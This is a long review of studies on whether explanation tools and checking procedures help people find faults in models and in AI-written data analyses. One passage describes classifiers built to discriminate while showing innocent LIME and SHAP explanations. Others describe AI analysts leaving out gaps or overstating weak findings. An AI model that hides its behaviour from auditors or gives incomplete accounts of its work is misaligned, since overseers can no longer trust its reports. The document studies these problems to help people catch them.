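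Knowing which inputs a model uses helps people see what it is missing, as with the planner who adds 40 units for the festival. Believing that they can correct how the model works seems to encourage people to replace its estimates with their own, even where the model's are better. For example, a planner might see "holiday +15" on a chart and cut it to 5 because the number feels high, although the model's estimate already draws on sales from many holidays.

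Feddersen's experiment best supports this distinction, because two of the groups saw the same parts of the same forecasts and only the group that could edit them did badly. The estate agents fit it too. They learned how the AI worked but couldn't alter its predictions, so they could only use the explanation to reconsider their own ability. The fashion company fits less well, because its employees could change the recommendation but not the formula, like the people in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. The difference would have to lie in what they thought they understood, and the evidence for that comes from interviews at one company. None of these studies compared a list of inputs with a full account of how the model works, in cases where people sometimes had private information and sometimes didn't.

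The distinction also fails when private information concerns the size of an effect. A planner who has worked at a store for ten years may know that most of its customers leave town on public holidays. If the model learned the effect of holidays from all the company's stores, its "+15" would be wrong for this one. Cutting it means correcting the model's workings, but for a good reason. Part of the test is whether the planner can name a fact that the model has no input for, rather than just a feeling that 15 is too many. The customers' holiday absence qualifies, unless the model already learns a separate holiday effect for each store. The coachload of tourists would also qualify if someone had seen it.

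## Do explanation tools reveal faults in the data and the model?

Explanation tools have revealed serious faults in models, but mostly to people who knew the subject well or already suspected a problem. Data scientists given the same kinds of tools missed most of the faults that researchers had planted in a dataset.

### Asthma and snow

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, they would have ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But the project also tried a method that learned readable rules, and one of the rules it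 learned was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

The researchers had no explanation of the neural networks themselves. They found the asthma rule in a simpler model and reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment. So they chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

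Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients. It was slightly more accurate than less readable methods such as random forests. It contained the asthma pattern they were looking for, which they could delete by setting one curve to zero. They also found some patterns that the first project had missed. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk too, perhaps for the same reason. The curve for heart rate hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates in that range. Apparently someone had recorded every normal heart rate as 0.

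The heart-rate discovery is good evidence that a readable model can expose a fault nobody suspected. But the people reading it had helped develop this kind of model, had doctors to consult and studied the curves closely. We also don't know how many faults they missed.

The other famous case is an experiment. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" whenever it saw snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same pictures again with LIME explanations, which left only the patches that had mattered most:

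| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow, because the two mistakes gave a strong hint. No group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later version of the experiment with a similar set of wolves and huskies. It included uninformative explanations to check whether any explanation simply makes people pay more attention. These made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers, so extra attention is unlikely to account for all of the improvement.

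Another, less famous experiment in the same paper is closer to ordinary analytics. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One scored 94.0% on test data but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on clues such as email headers and authors' names. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on test data and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. Mechanical Turk workers who saw explanations of both side by side were good at picking the better one. Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words for it to ignore, which took them less than 11 minutes over three rounds.

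These people needed no training in machine learning because they could see that an author's name has nothing to do with religion. It is just as easy to see that snow is irrelevant. Many faults in business data are harder to recognise because the input is relevant and only some of its values are wrong.

### Eleven data scientists and six problems

Kaur and colleagues tested explanation tools on faults of this kind. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work, then built those problems into census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a trained model. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had SHAP charts of a more complex model. The researchers asked each of them a question about every problem:

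| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education entered in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
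| Too few examples | How would you improve the model, given 20 of its mistakes? | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, but this overstates how much the tools helped, because an experienced data scientist could answer the last two questions without looking at a chart. Participants noticed the first four problems, which were in the data, in only 11 of 44 chances. The questions also made the problems easier to notice by pointing to the relevant inputs, and the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem.

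In the case of the missing ages, the charts correctly showed what the model had learned. The model treated being 38 as a sign of a high income, and the age chart had a spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP's for age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so the results were bound to match. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

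Everyone in this study used a tool, so it can't show whether the charts helped or hindered. It does show that even when an explanation is faithful to a faulty model, readers catch the fault only if they find the pattern odd and then go back to the data instead of thinking of a reason for the pattern.

Kaur and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they weren't ignoring the content altogether. But they were no less willing to deploy the model, and no more likely to mention a suspicion about it. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for use. One participant with scrambled charts made up a story in which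 education, marriage and race explained a high income, and found that the story made sense.

Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the scores in a chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for a chart of the whole model. Participants with more years of machine learning experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model.

### Why the additive model was easier to read

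People using the additive model answered more questions about the charts correctly than people using SHAP, and found the work less demanding. They were also more suspicious of the model when the charts were scrambled.

A likely reason is that in an additive model, being 38 adds the same amount for everyone, so a reader who understands the age curve knows everything the model does with age. The SHAP group had a model made of many decision trees, which combine inputs, so being 38 might count for more if the person is married or works long hours. SHAP therefore shows age as a cloud of dots, one for each person, and people of the same age can have different scores. The reader has to work out which other inputs cause the difference.

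SHAP's chart of a single prediction was also hard to measure by eye, and one participant asked whether it required calipers. Kaur and colleagues didn't test which of these differences mattered. Caruana, a co-author, had helped develop this kind of additive model, but the team had preregistered the comparison.

### A false cue that nobody suspects

A false cue, such as snow behind a wolf, predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Such cues also occur in practice, as when a model trained to detect hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Developers would most like explanations to reveal the cues they haven't thought of.

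In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. Heatmaps from most of the methods they tested clearly emphasised the background. But when the researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, heatmaps of a mislabelled picture looked much the same as those from a model trained with the correct label.

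They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that identified dog breeds, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it. With two of the three kinds of heatmap, the median rating fell from 4 for a sound model to 2 for one that relied on the background. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants recommended the faulty model even though most had noticed that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected. Participants were surer about rejecting models with other faults, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a false cue is more dangerous because its predictions can look fine until the cue disappears.

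The people in the previous experiment could see the cue in the heatmaps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They added three cues to pictures: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one case, they put the tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so a model meant to estimate bone age learned to rely on the tag. They tested heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. One ranks the training examples that most influenced a prediction. The other, TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has defined in advance, such as stripes.

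In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, some people got a warning about possible false cues and others didn't. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
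| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty model, since they lowered its rating from 4 to 3 while leaving the sound model at 4. Adebayo and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in concluding that none of the explanations worked without a warning, which they base on the fact that nobody clearly rejected the faulty model. Still, a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a company from releasing the model, and only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it.

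The warning matters because someone who already suspects a cue can test for it directly. The researchers confirmed that their models were faulty by adding the cue to pictures without it. They called a model faulty if it switched to the answer associated with the cue more than 85% of the time. An engineer who suspects the hospital tag can run the same test and get a clearer answer than any heatmap gives. Explanations would be most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects, but the evidence that they work is weakest for those cues.

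The evidence against explanation tools isn't conclusive either. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound models on untagged pictures, to simulate an engineer who has no tagged ones. For three of the four methods, the similarity scores were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is fairly weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The heatmaps therefore differed, but an engineer would normally have no sound model to compare with, and a difference wouldn't reveal what was wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some of them may be effective.

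### Heatmaps that raise false alarms

An explanation can also point to a fault that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues put the hospital tag on pictures and ran them through sound models that didn't rely on it. The heatmaps often highlighted the tag anyway. On the dog pictures, the heatmaps resembled a perfect map of the tag almost as closely for the sound model (similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the method) as for the faulty one (0.71 to 0.88).

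Guided Backpropagation, the method that was best at highlighting the tag, had already failed a basic test of faithfulness in the 2020 experiments. When the researchers replaced the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, which destroyed much of what it had learned, the method's heatmaps hardly changed. Heatmaps that depend so little on what a network has learned can't be a good description of it. The method may highlight a tag mainly because a tag stands out in the picture.

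*Feature salience* (2026) suggests that this problem is more general. In its experiments, which included tests with watermarks and image lightness, explanations depended on how much a feature stood out rather than on how informative it was for the task. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result on sound. Coughs were added to recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions, and the explanations located them with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But in the paper's example, the explanation of a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. The paper describes this as reasonable, since that model had probably been trained on very few coughs and one might well affect its answer.

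More faithful explanation methods seem to be better at finding faults. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), a method that scored higher than a related one on faithfulness tests was also the most promising for exposing a false cue in image backgrounds.

### How a chart can hide a fault

Charts of ordinary business data have their own weaknesses. The first is that they split credit among correlated inputs. In the store example, SHAP gave the promotion 25 units and the holiday 15. If the database recorded each promotion twice, once as a promotion and once as a discount label, and the model used both equally, the chart would show 12.5 units for each, and the holiday would look like the most important input. In the same way, a company could miss that its model relies on something it shouldn't, because several related inputs each get a small share. Readable models have a similar problem.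 Caruana and colleagues point out that their curves would change if someone added or removed a correlated input and retrained the model.

SHAP's results can also depend on how an analyst prepares an input, such as whether they enter age in years or in bands, according to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025).

Averaging can hide a fault that affects only a few cases. To summarise a whole model, SHAP's software usually ranks the inputs by the average size of their contributions, ignoring sign. If a typing error adds 90 units to the forecast for one store in a hundred, its average contribution is 0.9 units, so it would rank below an input that moves every forecast by one unit.

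*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) shows that an input's importance ranking can depend on the measure used, with examples from a model that predicts incomes from census data. Profits from selling assets ranked third by average importance but were among the three most important inputs for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average but were in the top three for 34%. Losses on assets ranked eighth by average but second by range, the gap between an input's highest and lowest contributions, because a few people had unusually large losses.

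Okeson and colleagues gave seven experienced developers four rankings instead of one. As intended, the developers became less sure that they understood the model, and most of them used disagreements between the rankings to decide where to look. One noticed a group of patients in a medical dataset whose diastolic blood pressure was below 20. This is hardly possible in a living person, so the values were probably missing or mistyped. However, the developers worried that they wouldn't have time for several rankings in their own work.

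### A model built to look innocent

The faults so far have been accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can hide a fault on purpose. They built classifiers that made decisions about real people based only on race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations for them.

The trick is possible because both methods test a model on altered copies of a case, many of which are unlike any real case. A model that can distinguish these copies from real cases can discriminate against real people while treating the copies fairly, and the explanation will then mostly describe how it treats the copies. A bank that buys a credit model therefore can't rely on SHAP charts to prove that the model is fair.

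The bank could catch this model without an explanation by comparing its decisions for men and women, because the deception works only on the altered copies and the decisions about real applicants are as biased as before. But this test, like the one for the hospital tag, finds only faults that someone has thought to check for.

Altered copies of the data can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. If a store always cuts prices during promotions, a copy that shows a promotion at full price is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's forecast for it is little more than a guess. SHAP may still use that forecast to calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

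### Looking for faults automatically

Newer methods search for suspicious behaviour instead of relying on someone to notice it in a chart. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that look for images for which the model's explanation is unusual, or for unusual patterns inside the model. This shortens the list to check, but an expert often still has to review it, because unusual reasoning may still be medically sound.

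Another approach uses sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into many features that people can try to name. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that these have shown promise when the false cue is simple and may help find mislabelled examples, but that they often fail on data unlike the training data. It describes detecting false cues as still a significant challenge for current methods.

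Someone who finds a false cue also needs a way to remove it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a method for models that predict from a list of concepts. Users mark the concepts that shouldn't matter, much as Ribeiro and colleagues' participants marked words, and the developers then retrain the model without those concepts.

Even a tool that revealed every odd pattern in a model would not show which ones were faults, because that depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under current care. The low predicted risk for asthma patients is correct for that purpose, but it could be fatal if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home.

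## Can analysts check an analysis that an AI has done for them?

Analysts can check an AI's analysis, but they often miss its mistakes, even after being warned to look for them. Checking an analysis differs from judging a forecast. The planner in the store example gets a number from a model and a chart of what pushed it up or down. An analyst who uses a language model types a question, and the AI writes a query or some code, runs it and reports a finding. The explanation is the record of that work: a list of steps in plain language, the code, the intermediate tables and a written summary.

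In some ways, an AI's analysis of past data should be easier to check than a forecast. The code that produced a result describes the calculation faithfully, since anyone who runs it on the same data should get the same result. The analyst can also check a claim about last year's sales against last year's data, while the data needed to check a forecast doesn't exist yet. If Fok and Weld are right about verification, explanations should therefore be unusually useful here. But checking everything could take as long as doing the analysis, so the analyst has to choose what to check.

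### Five units or two products

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) describes three imaginary analysts at an online retailer who want to know how many different products bought in November were returned, because those products may have quality problems. Two of them calculate the number themselves, one in a spreadsheet and the other in Python, and both get 2. The third, Alex, uploads the data and asks an AI how many "items" bought in November were returned. The AI answers 5. Alex reads its explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer.

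The AI had added up the units. Each row of the data is an order for one product, with a quantity, and only two rows are left after filtering for returns from November. With invented product codes, dates and quantities, they might look like this:

| Product code | Order date | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-17 | 6 November | 2 | Returned to seller |
| B-42 | 21 November | 3 | Returned to seller |

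Anyone looking for a number of products can see the mistake in this intermediate table. They can also find it in the code, but only if they notice that the code sums the quantities instead of counting the product codes. The plain-language explanation can easily hide the mistake. "I selected the November returns and counted the items" would be true of both calculations, because "items" is as ambiguous in the explanation as it was in the question. The answer alone doesn't reveal the mistake, since 5 is a plausible number of returned products.

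The AI's arithmetic was right, but it answered a different question from the one the company meant. Running the code again would only produce the same answer, 5. To catch the mistake, someone has to know what the company meant to ask.

### How professionals go about it

Gu and colleagues watched 22 people who analyse data at a large software company check analyses produced by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The analyses answered questions written by data scientists, and most contained a mistake. Participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables, and they thought aloud as they worked.

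They usually began with what the AI had done, in 41 of 52 checks. Once something looked wrong, they often turned to the data. Of the 31 times that someone noticed a possible problem and kept investigating, they went on mainly with the data 17 times. They also combined the two kinds of evidence, using tables to follow the AI's steps and the steps to find out where a table had come from. They needed both because different mistakes showed up in different places:

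| Mistake in the analysis | Where a participant noticed it |
|---|---|
| A list of top Nivea products left out the brand "Nivea Men" | The data tables |
| The AI filtered flights in the wrong order | The plain-language steps |
| The AI took a column labelled "2021" for a hotel's 2021 ranking | The AI's stated assumption about that column |
| A list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World* | The AI's summary of its result |

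The Nivea mistake is hard to find from the steps because selecting the brand "Nivea" seems to match the question exactly. Analysts can discover the second brand name only by looking at the data. The hotel mistake was easier to find because the AI had written down its guess about the column. Gu and colleagues noticed that people often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions like this.

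Participants who didn't know Python could still follow the work if they knew another way of handling data. One translated each step into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and compared it with what they would have done.

Following the AI's steps could also mislead people. Four participants checked the November question, and one, a programme manager with ten years' experience, went through the original data by hand. But they used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the result when it matched. A data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study made a similar mistake by testing a model's explanation against the same faulty data that had produced it.

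The conditions in this study favoured careful checking. A practice task had shown participants that the AI makes mistakes, and they had no other work to do. Analysts may check less carefully in everyday work. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 people who make data visualisations described how they check a language model's work. Eight looked for visible errors, four ran the code, three compared the result with the raw data and two read the code. Looking for visible errors would catch a film in the wrong list, but not a 5 that should be a 2.

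### How many mistakes do people catch?

Business users who can't read code have to rely on the AI's description of its work. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of data from an imaginary TV company. A language model had done the analyses, and the researchers had edited its explanations where necessary to describe the code accurately. To encourage suspicion, they noted on every task that the AI often makes mistakes, had participants restate its method in their own words, and gave the three best performers a bonus.

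Participants caught none of the flaws consistently, and there were serious flaws that nobody caught. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000, and half of the participants noticed. In another, it explained peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most of these marketing professionals missed the omission, although spotting it required no technical knowledge. Participants were better at spotting a bad step than a missing one, and nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales model.

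Virk and Liu then tested two changes on 18 more professionals. When the explanation separated the steps clearly, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When it also listed two alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed. But on half of the tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. The groups are so small that chance could explain any of these differences. The model, Llama 3.1, is old, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

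*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with random assignment. In it, 90 people whose work involves data analysis rated ten statements about visits to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. One was that email brought in about 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the analysis had not been limited to that age group, so the figure was for all ages. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw Python code and its output, and a third also saw the steps and results behind each claim, laid out without code by a tool that Law and colleagues had built.

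| What participants saw | Rating of correct statements | Rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps and results, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones, which isn't surprising because they had nothing to check them against. Seeing the code helped a lot, even though about half of the people who saw it were beginners or had never coded. But on average they were undecided about statements that were plainly wrong, rating them 0.03. They also rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80, even though four in ten of its statements were false.

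In the experiment in the last row, the tool had already found the errors and marked them in red, so people only had to believe it. The large effect therefore doesn't show whether the steps help people find a mistake for themselves. Testing that would require a group that saw the same steps without the red marks. Law and colleagues' other experiment left out the marks, and code and steps each raised ratings from 0.93 to about 2.5. But all its statements were correct, so people had good reason to trust the AI more and no mistakes to catch, as in Gao and colleagues' code-review experiment.

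People also miss mistakes when they check an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the answers of an agent that operates a computer. When they had a detailed log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster, much as Gu and colleagues had observed, and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

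### Does showing the SQL save work?

Some companies let staff ask questions of a database in ordinary language, and an AI translates each question into SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, tested how much work this saves people who already know SQL. They randomly assigned 20 analysts and graduate students either to write 12 queries by hand or to use a commercial tool based on GPT-4o. Users could read and edit the tool's SQL before running it.

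| | By hand | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per query | 10.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Correct answers | 64% | 46% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The tool made people faster but not more accurate. Its users may have been less accurate, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Part of the difference came from one session in which the tool kept timing out. Excluding that session, its users got 50% right.

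Ipeirotis and Zheng conclude that the tool shifted the work rather than eliminating it. People who wrote their own SQL explored the database first, while users of the tool left much of that to the AI and concentrated on checking its query. They base this on recordings of only four of the tool's users, and they understate the time saved. But if people finish sooner and get more answers wrong, someone else may have to spend the saved time finding the errors.

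Those errors would be hard to find, because more than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. In one task, participants had to count the authors named Adam. Four of the tool's ten users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name (`'%Adam%'`) instead of only at the start (`'Adam%'`). It returned 39 instead of 21 because it also counted Abigail, Ansel and Douglas Adams. The query was on the screen, so someone who knows SQL could have spotted the extra percent sign. A list of the matching names would have shown anyone the mistake, but the task required only a count.

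How satisfied the tool's users sounded was a poor guide to whether they were right. They said something positive about their progress in 23 recorded tasks, and got ten of those wrong.

Explanations of the SQL had mixed results in earlier studies summarised by Ipeirotis and Zheng. Ning and colleagues tested a step-by-step explanation, a diagram and a dialogue with the system. None made people significantly faster or more accurate than editing the SQL, although people preferred the step-by-step explanation. SQLucid shows which parts of a question correspond to which parts of the SQL, and lets people make corrections directly. In a study of 30 people, its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two older systems.

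A debugger lets people watch a query run instead of reading about it. With Hu, Chen and colleagues' *I-Rex* (2026), a user can click on a suspicious total, trace it back to the rows that produced it and see how the query treated each one. The researchers tested it in 2022 on students who were looking for bugs in two SQL queries:

| | Without the debugger | With the debugger |
|---|---|---|
| First query, time | 20.6 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
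| First query, bugs found | 1.18 of 2 | 1.13 of 2 |
| Second query, time | 27.6 minutes | 19.1 minutes |
| Second query, bugs found | 1.85 of 3 | 1.91 of 3 |

The debugger saved about eight minutes per query but didn't help students find more bugs. Some of the time saved may be due to practice, because students could use the debugger only on their second problem, and they chose whether to use it. More worryingly, students found only about three in five bugs, even though they knew the queries were wrong and could see both the wrong output and the right one. An analyst checking an AI-written query usually has no correct output to compare it with. The experiment didn't involve AI, but the students, like that analyst, were looking for faults in SQL they hadn't written.

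### Can another AI find the error?

Companies could also have a data agent do the checking. A data agent is an AI system that works through databases and the code around them. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests whether such agents can find the cause of an error. In its example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no error message appears. The cause is three steps back, in a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The error passes from there to the payments, then to the revenue table, and finally to the dashboard.

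The researchers planted faults in working databases, so they knew the true cause and which tables or files an agent would need to open to establish it. Seven commercial models, all available by early July 2026, found the right cause 48% of the time on average. The best model scored 69% and the worst 20%. Newer models would probably do better. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported, meaning the agent had opened fewer than half of the relevant tables or files.

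Those unsupported answers are less alarming than they sound, because all 75 came from cases with an explicit failure, such as an error message, and some messages named the faulty column. All 105 correct answers about silent errors, like the one in the revenue example, had enough evidence. Kwok and colleagues' method would still be useful to an analyst. Software can record which tables an agent opened, so the analyst can check whether it looked at the exchange rates without relying on the agent's own account.

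AI systems that audit a finished report also miss things. In a test in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a report gave the rate at which a model confused two rare categories as 34%, when the true figure was 43%. Four of nine AI auditors missed the error because the correct figure was in a notebook's output and not in the main table of results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that the AI got the direction of a finding wrong in fewer than 1% of analyses, for example by calling a hypothesis supported when the effect pointed the other way. An AI auditor with the full transcript didn't catch these errors consistently, and the researchers corrected them with a fixed rule that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction.

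A fixed rule would also have caught the November mistake, because a count of different products can't be larger than the number of rows it comes from, and the AI found five "items" in two rows. But someone would have had to specify that the answer should be a count of products, and anyone who had thought of that would probably have worded the question differently.

### What the AI leaves out

Most people will read the AI's summary before anything else, and it may not mention everything that went wrong. Suppose an AI can't find the sales file for one region, adds up the other regions' files and reports the total as national sales without mentioning the gap. The total is too low, even though the code correctly adds the files it has.

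As with "Nivea Men", the analyst has to notice that something is missing, which Virk and Liu's participants found especially hard. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what drove its answer, and Kwok and colleagues cite evidence that this omission is common.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts to have AI do research on its own, recommends checking the raw data and logs instead of the model's interpretation of them. It warns that language models tend to interpret errors as meaningful results and to overrate mediocre findings.

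Even a complete and accurate report describes only the analysis that the AI ran. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI analysts opposing personas, and the analysts reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The conclusions still diverged among the 86% of analyses in which an AI reviewer found no major methodological error. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics also examined 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had done them. For 31 of these, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. A human analyst who checked one of these analyses step by step would usually find no major error, and wouldn't learn that another reasonable analysis gives the opposite answer. They would have to ask for the analysis again with different choices to find that out, which takes much less effort now that an AI does the work.

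## Which designs make people check an AI's advice instead of accepting it?

People check an AI's advice more often when checking takes little effort, when they earn more for a right answer, or when the system withholds its answer. But designs that reduce overreliance often make people reject more good advice too, so whether these designs improve decisions depends on how often the AI is right.

The effort of checking matters because skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose one forecast in 20 is badly wrong, each bad one costs the store $200, and a careful check catches half of them. A check then saves the store $5 on average. If it takes ten minutes and the planner's time costs $36 an hour, the check costs $6, so the store does better without it. An explanation that cut the check to two minutes would reduce its cost to $1.20. The planner might still skip it, because checking is extra work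 for the planner and only the store loses money on a bad forecast.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people roughly weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit, mostly without noticing. They think explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. With Bansal and colleagues' law questions, for example, reading the AI's argument was about as much work as reading the passage.

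In one experiment, people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

The first experiment had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Without the highlighted route, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). The route made no difference in either size, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), which were hard to solve but where a route was still fairly easy to trace.

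In later experiments, explanations that took less effort to understand reduced overreliance more. A highlighted route is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up", which the reader has to map onto the maze. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, they valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanations were easier to use.

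The mazes were an unusually favourable test because the explanation contained a visible fault every time the AI was wrong. A SHAP chart of a wrong forecast usually looks much like a chart of a right one. Still, the results add a condition to Fok and Weld's argument about verification. Checking the AI's advice has to take little effort, as well as being possible.

### Answering first, or waiting

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, requires people to think about a decision. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of it on decisions about nutrition. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change it. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

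These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed the AI less when it was right, and overall performance did not improve significantly. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a problem for companies because staff who dislike a waiting screen will ask to have it removed or do something else during the 30-second wait.

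Experienced professionals may also stick too closely to their first answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which radiologists who had to judge an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice used that advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. A planner who has already written down an estimate of 150 may be similarly reluctant to accept an AI forecast of 130.

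In the 2021 experiment, cognitive forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. If that holds generally, these designs are less useful for people who aren't inclined to check an AI's advice.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, looked for a similar difference among 288 people who judged eight loan applications. Among those who saw explanations, people with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than those with a low need, and they found the work no less demanding. Both groups said they paid most attention to the applicant's details, then to the explanation, and least to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

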